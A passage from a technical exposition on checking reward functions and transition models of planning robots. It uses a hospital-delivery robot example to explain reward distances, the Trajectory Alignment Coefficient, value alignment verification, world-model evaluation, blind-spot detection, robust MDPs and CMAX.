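The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. In the polytope of occupancy frequencies, it reflects the angle between the two reward directions after discarding the parts that make no difference to any policy.

Suppose one policy is replaced with another that the written reward rates at least as highly. The guarantee bounds how much this switch can lose under the intended reward. As a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, the largest possible loss lies between $L\,d$ and $U\,d$, where $d$ is the distance between the two rewards and $L$ and $U$ are positive constants that depend on the environment. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC has no such guarantee because its bound depends on the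 size of the rewards, which can be large even when the gap between policies is tiny. This can happen when the largest reward is hard to reach, as in the three-state example of means mistaken for ends.

The worst-case loss can be much larger than the loss from the policy a planner chooses. With a disturbance weight of 2.1, the corridor has a written cost of 6.1, as does a policy that takes the outside path four times in five and the bridge otherwise. The intended cost is 6.1 for that mixture and 9 for the corridor. The worst case is a switch from the mixture to the corridor, which loses 2.9 minutes out of a possible 3. A planner that finds the best policy under this reward still takes the outside path and has no regret. STARC's guarantee also covers the policies that a weaker search might settle for.

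Skalse and colleagues compared these distances with the regret of optimal policies on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random tasks. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC. In a continuous task with a robot arm, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, which should have a distance of 0, and 1.71 for a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates put the candidate rewards in a sensible order, but they shouldn't be read as amounts of regret.

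All three distances need a reference reward, and if the hospital staff had one they fully trusted, they would give it to the robot. Wulfe and colleagues suggest comparing a retrained reward with an older version that has worked well, which is a more realistic use. A large distance would be a reason to look closely at the new reward before deploying it.

### Asking people to rank behaviours

People who can't write a reward function can often say which of two trips they prefer. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, measures how well a reward function agrees with such preferences. It is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

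$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Rescaling the reward never changes the result, and neither does shaping as long as the two behaviours in each pair start in the same way.

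The hospital staff rank the outside path first, the bridge second and the corridor last. That gives three pairs and no ties, so the coefficient is $(P-Q)/3$.

| Written reward | Its ranking, best first | Coefficient | Route chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Path, bridge, corridor | 1 | Outside path | 0 |
| Omits the disturbance | Corridor, path, bridge | −1/3 | Ward corridor | 3 |
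| Disturbance weight of 2.1 | Path, corridor, bridge | 1/3 | Outside path | 0 |
| Turning back at the bridge costs 8 instead of 10 | Bridge, path, corridor | 1/3 | Footbridge | 0.5 |

The last two rewards have the same score, but only one of them sends the robot the wrong way. The coefficient treats a swap at the bottom of the ranking like a swap at the top, although only the top determines what a perfect planner does. It also ignores how much each swap matters. With 12 behaviours, and so 66 pairs, a reward that swaps only the top two behaviours scores 0.97, but a perfect planner using it chooses the wrong one. The planner would choose correctly with a reward that puts the best behaviour first and reverses the other 11, yet that reward scores −0.67.

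In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten averages 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would disagree with that ranking, but the other five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is 0.67. The flaw is the same sort of risk tolerance that Knox and colleagues found when they applied their sanity checks to published driving rewards. Someone who looked only at the coefficient could think the flaw was minor, so it is better to inspect each pair that the person and the reward rank differently.

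A score of 1 means that the reward function puts the ranked behaviours in the same order as people did, but the planner can still find a behaviour that nobody thought to rank. The ranking may also rest on a mistaken belief. If staff wrongly think that the bridge is nearly always open, they would rank the bridge route first, and the correct reward would score only 1/3. Ranking actual trips, with the open and closed bridge as separate cases, would avoid this problem.

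### Does the score help people choose and tune rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, in a version of the grid world where an agent has to eat and drink. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs and chose between pairs of reward functions. The researchers then trained agents on both functions in each pair to see which was better.

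| Help provided | Share of right choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

The differences in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The recorded times also did not include the time spent ranking the runs.

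The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking was based on the number of steps without hunger, which the researchers also used to judge the trained agents. Participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher score. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes. Ranking 12 runs may be enough in this grid world, since scores from 12 runs closely tracked scores from 1,200, but a task with more kinds of behaviour would probably need more runs.

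*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) reported a harder test, in which 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. One of the researchers had watched pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see how their current weights scored both clips in 15 of these pairs, but only six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

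The difference was significant at p = 0.042, but the test was apparently one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Judging from the published average and standard error for the group of five, one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never worked. One more success in that group could have removed much of the difference. Participants who had the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

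To avoid this manual work, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. For each pair of runs, it takes

$$y\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\big),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two runs, and $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. When $\alpha$ is very large, each pair adds almost exactly 1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement. A reward that is badly wrong about one pair therefore loses no more than a reward that is slightly wrong, which limits the effect of mislabelled pairs. In three standard simulations, the resulting rewards did as well as or better than those trained with the usual loss function. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they produced more distinct driving styles.

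### When the reference reward is wrong

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the reward supplied with a simulator is the true one, though researchers often treat it that way. The paper studies systems that use language models to write several reward programs, train agents on them and revise the programs based on the results. One of these systems, CARD, first checks whether a proposed reward ranks successful runs above failed ones, which is close to what the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures.

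The study compared six published systems and tested 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Two of the researchers then watched the trained agents and rated whether they had completed their tasks.

| Simulated tasks | Correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm handles objects | 0.78 |
| Assistax: a robot helps a patient | 0.36 |
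| HumanoidBench: a humanoid robot moves around | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed instead of walking or crawling. To check that training wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. A perfect copy of these reference rewards would still have had a distance of zero from them under a measure such as EPIC.

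The low correlation on Assistax may not be the benchmark's fault, since a person watching a video can't see how hard a robot presses. One policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pushed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Someone ranking video clips could easily have approved it, so raters also need measurements such as contact force. Even with good information, they may disagree about style. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for whether the task was complete but only 0.54 for whether the movement looked natural.

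### A driving test for robots

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward matches a ranking. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) instead tests whether a robot's best policies are also best for the person, and looks for the smallest set of questions needed to find out. The paper compares this test to a driving test because the same questions work for every robot.

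They assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and disturbances, and that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same features. From the person's reward, a program works out the best action $a$ in each state and compares it with every worse action $b$. Each comparison puts a condition on the robot's weights $w'$:

$$w'^{\top}\big(\Phi^{(s,a)}-\Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0$$

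$\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the discounted total of each feature that the person's best policy would collect after taking $a$ in $s$. If the robot's weights meet all the conditions, every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person. The program drops the many conditions that follow from others and turns the rest into questions.

In the hospital, two conditions remain. The path must rank above the corridor, which requires a disturbance to count for more than 2 minutes, and above the bridge, which requires shorter trips to be better. The staff could therefore ask whether the robot prefers 6 quiet minutes to 4 minutes with a disturbance, and 6 minutes to 6.5. A robot with a disturbance weight of 2.1 passes, although its rank correlation with the staff's preferences is only 1/3. A robot with a weight of 500 also passes, but the test certifies it only for this building.

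Brown and colleagues prove that testing a robot in two specially designed environments is enough to cover every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which is possible only in theory.

Planners are easier to test this way than most trained agents because anyone with access to the planner can read its weights and check the conditions directly. If a robot can only state preferences between trips, a short list of comparisons can be enough. No test can be conclusive if the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, because a robot that sometimes acts at random may answer correctly and act differently later.

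Brown and colleagues used a driving simulator to build tests from a simulated person's preferences. The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. Real people's answers are noisier than a simulated person's, and their preferences may not fit a weighted sum of the chosen features. Brown and colleagues see the pilot as a hint that the method can work with real people, but 72% accuracy is far too low to certify a car.

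The guarantee also assumes that the robot optimises its reward perfectly. A planner with the right weights can pass the test and still drive badly because its search is weak. Missing features are harder to notice. If neither the robot nor the tester has a feature for disturbances, no test question will cover them.

A wrong transition model can also remove questions from the test. If staff believe that the robot can't open the ward doors, they would generate the test for a building where the only routes are the path and the bridge. That test would check only whether the reward function ranks shorter trips higher. A robot whose reward depends only on travel time would pass, then open the doors and drive through the ward.

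## How can a wrong transition model be found before deployment?

A planner's transition model and reward need separate checks. The usual check of the model measures how well it predicts data it wasn't trained on. Suppose the hospital robot has logged 1,000 trips, 990 by the outside path and 10 by the footbridge route, and its model treats the bridge as always open. The bridge was closed on about 5 of the 10 footbridge trips, so the model predicts about 99.5% of all trips correctly. But the planner will send the robot to the bridge every time, and the model will be wrong on about half of those trips.

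In their key-and-door task, Wang and colleagues found that learned transition models were systematically wrong about rare events that decided whether a plan worked. These errors added little to the models' total error.

### Testing the plans the planner prefers

In a better test, the planner chooses its plans first. Engineers then run them on the robot, with someone ready to stop it, or in a simulator they trust more than the model, and compare each predicted result with what happened. Five supervised trips to the bridge would very probably show that a map marking it as always open is wrong, because the chance of finding it open all five times is 1 in 32.

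Smaller errors take much longer to find. If the bridge is really open half the time, the robot needs roughly 190 trips before a 95% confidence interval excludes 4/7, the probability above which trying the bridge is worthwhile. Engineers also have to repeat the test after each correction, since the planner may switch to plans that nobody has checked.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests whether actions have the right effects in a learned model. The audit runs the same actions from the same starting point in the environment and in the model, then compares how much a task-relevant variable changes. Before attributing a mismatch to the transition model, it checks that the variable can be read from the model's internal state and that the actions have a measurable effect.

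Three versions of one world model failed this audit on a simulated running robot. They predicted how an action would change the robot's speed after five steps less accurately than if they had assumed no effect. The overall change in the model's internal features still pointed in nearly the right direction, so a general accuracy score would have looked fine. Five versions of another model did about as well as assuming no effect, so not every model fails as badly. Accurate reward predictions did not ensure good planning either. Among five sizes of a third model, the largest was almost the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting how actions changed the robot's movement, and it planned very badly.

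### A robot learns where its model works

LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, tested a robot arm that waters a plant. In the arm's hand-written model, a measured pourer releases 15 millilitres when tilted past 130 degrees, and the water lands in the pot if the pourer is above it. The model omits the plant, whose leaves can deflect the water.

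The researchers did not try to model the leaves. They trained a second model to predict how far the first would be from the truth for any given action. This error model gives an expected deviation $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and at test time the planner may use an action only if

$$\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a) < d_{\max},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest deviation the task can tolerate and a higher $\beta$ makes the robot more cautious.

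Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The planner generates several motions that would reach the goal if the hand-written model were right.
2. The robot picks one whose steps have a low expected deviation or a high uncertainty, so it avoids motions that it already knows will go wrong.
3. It carries out the motion and records the difference between the predicted and observed results.
4. After every two motions, it updates the error model. The planner takes more risks early in training than later.

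A test counted as a success if the water reached the pot with no more than 5 millilitres spilled. LaGrassa and colleagues report an improvement of about 80% after four real motions, which took about 3 minutes each. By the fifth round, the robot had learned to pour from above the pot but below the leaves.

Another version of the robot practised random motions instead of ones that led to the goal. Its error model distinguished accurate predictions from inaccurate ones well, but the planner never found a plan because the robot had too little data about the motions it needed. Choosing goal-directed motions accounted for most of the improvement on the real arm. Picking the most informative of them helped clearly in simulation but only modestly on the real arm, where each round had just five test problems.

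The method works only if the robot observes whatever causes the errors. If the leaves move and the robot doesn't track them, it treats the resulting errors as noise and may rule out actions that are safe. The error model also doesn't scale to tasks with many variables. In the test with a real pot and plant, the two stayed in a fixed arrangement.

### When several models agree and are all wrong

Real trials are expensive, so engineers often look for a warning sign that needs none. They train several models on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula for $M$ models:

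$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2$$

$\hat f_m(s,a)$ is model $m$'s prediction, and $\mu(s,a)$ is now the average prediction. A planner can avoid actions for which $u$ is large. But if all the models were trained on data from weeks when the footbridge was open, they will all predict that it is always open.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found this problem in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors, changed the physics partway through a run, and measured how the models' disagreement and their actual errors responded. These are the ratios to identical runs without the change:

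| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Mismatch between predicted and actual image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Pusher grips the block | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the models made much larger errors but agreed more with each other. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did. Comparing each prediction with what the camera then recorded (last column) detected the changes, but only after the robot had acted.

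The predictors barely used the block's past motion, which would reveal a slippery floor. All the training data had the same friction, so they could fit the data without it. Training more predictors on the same data probably wouldn't help. Disagreement among the predictors was more useful under familiar conditions, where its rank correlation with the error one step ahead was 0.56. That correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps, and a planner has to predict many steps ahead.

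Khan and Šiljak studied only one task, and the three predictors received only about 5% as much training as the published model they imitated, although that model also ignored the block's motion. Vakalis found that disagreement predicted error well only near the training data, so low disagreement is weak evidence that a model is safe to use in new situations.

### Can a learned world model replace real tests?

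Some developers use a learned world model as the test environment. It generates video of what a robot would do, and a person or another AI system judges whether the robot succeeded. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), success rates estimated this way for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates, over 540 evaluations. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real trials.

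The results in *AnyRank* (2026) are less encouraging, because the high correlation across seven policies depended on including one of them, and the world model was little help in ranking the others. Correlation also ignores constant bias, so a model that adds 20 points to every policy's true success rate would still have a correlation of 1. World models tend to be too optimistic. For example, the baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. Extra training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

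Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, *WorldFailBench*, which checks whether these models reproduce how a robot fails. They ran the same policies in seven world models and in a standard simulator. Across policies, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, but the correlation for the stage of the task at which policies failed was only 0.05. When they compared repeated runs of the simulator with each other, both correlations were at least 0.90.

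They also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across all pairs, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. This is partly because the pairs were chosen for their large changes, which even random guesses would usually understate. But the models also often got the direction wrong, and a developer relying on them would miss the conditions under which the robot stops working.

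This problem is difficult to fix. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) made a model more sensitive to failed actions, but using the model to choose between actions produced no statistically established improvement in the robot's success. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the system judging the videos adds its own errors, and recommends real-world checks for uncertain cases. For now, these models seem best suited to helping developers decide which real tests to run first, but a good result in generated video is not enough to approve a robot.

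### Situations that look the same to the agent

Sometimes the model is wrong because it omits a feature. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car sees an ambulance as an ordinary vehicle and keeps driving. The paper calls a simulator state a blind spot if it corresponds to at least one real situation in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable.

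One bad outcome is enough to prove that a state is a blind spot, but a state can still be one after any number of good outcomes. If the hospital robot's model has no variable for ice, it represents the outside path the same way on frosty and mild mornings, so fifty safe trips in summer don't show that the path is safe in January.

In their method, an expert either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it. The program combines the resulting labels, accounting for misleading ones, and trains a classifier to predict which other states are likely to be blind spots. The agent then asks for help in those states. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, as when ambulances are larger than most cars.

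Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games with a simulated expert. In one, a bird has to fly low near copper pipes but can't tell copper from steel. These results are for an expert who objected only to serious mistakes:

| When the agent asks for help | Average reward | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| In blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
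| In blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| The same, after the expert reviewed each difference | −373 | 5% |

The expert's demonstrations kept the bird low near copper pipes, so they contained little information about the dangerous states the agent would reach by flying high. Reviewing the differences between the agent's actions and the expert's then removed most of the remaining warnings, because the agent's actions were still acceptable at that point. Corrections worked better because the agent was flying, so the data came from the states it would visit. Even so, the agent's reward stayed far below that of an agent that always asked.

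### Asking an agent what its actions do

Someone who buys a robot may have no access to its model. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) recover a symbolic model by giving the agent short plans to try in a simulator. For each plan, the agent reports how many steps it completed and which facts held when it stopped.

Even two actions and five facts allow about 280 million possible models, too many to try one by one. The program therefore considers one detail at a time, such as whether a package must be at the depot before a truck can load it. It builds partial models that differ in that detail and uses a planner to find a sequence of actions for which they predict different results. An answer that rules out a partial model also rules out every complete model built from it.

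Suppose a candidate model specifies that loading puts a package in the truck but omits that the package leaves the depot. The program gives the agent a plan to load the same package twice. Both steps should work under the candidate model, but the agent completes only the first, and the package is no longer at the depot. The candidate model is therefore missing an effect.

Verma and colleagues prove that the process ends with models that are functionally equivalent to the agent's. The process took 17 queries for a domain with three actions and 535 for a card game with ten actions. The proof assumes that actions have definite outcomes and that the user's vocabulary can describe them. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes and identifies conditions under which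 it converges to the right model.

With a few such queries, the hospital staff who think the robot can't open the ward doors would correct their mistake before writing a cost function. But the answers are only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulated bridge is always open, it will always be open in the recovered model too.

Agents based on language models have no explicit transition model to inspect, but they can also be tested against hidden formal rules. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents 50 tasks described in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL file that the agents couldn't see. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but at most 40% when it acted one step at a time. Most failures came from actions whose preconditions didn't hold. The agents could look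 up the current state at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions. They recognised an unsolvable task in 9% of cases.

The study used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which don't reason at length before answering. Those figures therefore don't describe newer models, which rivalled the best classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. The study's test is still useful because, unlike a success rate, it identifies the first action that the agent misunderstood.

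### Planning for the worst model in a set

Testing rarely settles the transition model completely. A robust MDP replaces the single model with a set of possible ones and chooses the action whose worst case is best:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{T\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

$\mathcal U(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions over the next state that the designer considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. Because the minimum applies to each state and action separately, value iteration still works, with one extra minimisation at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) discusses robust MDPs together with ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for a dislike of unknown probabilities.

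Suppose the hospital staff know only that the bridge is open with a probability $p$ between 0.3 and 0.9. Trying it takes $10-7p$ minutes on average.

| Route | Cost if $p=0.3$ | Cost if $p=0.9$ | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside path | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Footbridge | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Ward corridor | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.3 |

The robust planner takes the path because the bridge's worst-case expected time is 7.9 minutes. This is the right choice at the true figure of 50%, but at 90% it would add 2.3 minutes to each trip. A planner that minimised its largest regret would try the bridge. So would one that used the middle of the range, 60%, which gives the bridge an expected time of 5.8 minutes.

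Caution reduces a robust planner's performance more as the number of uncertain steps grows, because the planner assumes that every one of them will turn out as badly as the uncertainty set allows, even if it is very unlikely that they all will.

A smaller uncertainty set reduces the time lost to caution but is more likely to exclude the true value. If the staff wrongly narrowed the range to between 60% and 90%, the worst case for the bridge would be 5.8 minutes, so the robot would choose it over the 6-minute path. Its trips would actually average 6.5 minutes. The set also covers only the uncertainty that somebody thought to include. This one treats the path as certain to take 6 minutes, so if builders had closed it, the robust planner would be no better prepared than an ordinary one.

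### Avoiding what went wrong last time

*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza et al., 2020) introduces CMAX, a method that does not need a set of models. The robot plans with the model it has and compares the result of each action with the model's prediction. If they differ, CMAX leaves the model unchanged but raises the cost of that action in that state to the total number of states, $|S|$. Since normal steps cost at most 1, the planner then tries almost any other route first.

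The guarantee requires that, wherever the robot is, some path to the goal avoids every transition it has already found to be wrong. The robot then reaches the goal in at most $|S|^2$ steps if its initial cost estimates are not too high. If it can search all the states before each step, the limit is $|S|(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of wrong transitions. With 100 states and 5 wrong transitions, the limit is 600 steps instead of 10,000.

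Vemula and colleagues tried CMAX on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot's model treated a heavy dumbbell as light, so the robot planned to lift it over a box. The arm reached its strength limit partway up. After marking the upward movements as wrong, the robot carried the dumbbell around behind the box. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object. In another test, a shoulder joint didn't work, and the robot used its other joints to reach the target in 13 steps instead of 10.

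In a simulated pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. A planner that knew about the obstacles succeeded in 17, and two methods that tried to learn corrections to the model succeeded in 3 and 10. CMAX was less suitable when most of the model was wrong. On a grid where 80% of the squares were icy, it took 2,869 steps on average, while Q-learning, which learned from experience, took 996.

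CMAX finds errors when the agent acts on them, so it belongs in supervised trials or in tasks where a first mistake does no serious harm. It also assumes that each action always has the same result. If the hospital robot found the bridge closed once, it would avoid the bridge from then on, even if the bridge were open 90% of the time. A later version, *CMAX++* (2020), can reach the goal through transitions that the model gets wrong, and its guarantee holds if the model never overestimates the remaining cost.

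### Why these checks miss a wrong reward

Comparing predictions with outcomes can't reveal an error in the reward, because neither the predictions nor the outcomes being compared include it. Suppose the hospital robot's cost function counts only minutes and its map is perfect. The robot predicts that the corridor will take 4 minutes and wake the patients, and it does. The deviation is zero, several models would make the same prediction, and CMAX would have nothing to avoid. A robust planner would also choose the corridor, since the corridor's worst-case time is still 4 minutes.

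The blind-spot method is a partial exception. An expert who sees the robot enter the ward can object whatever the cause, and the robot can learn to ask for help there. But the objection doesn't identify the cause, so engineers who assume the map is wrong could spend weeks improving a correct map.
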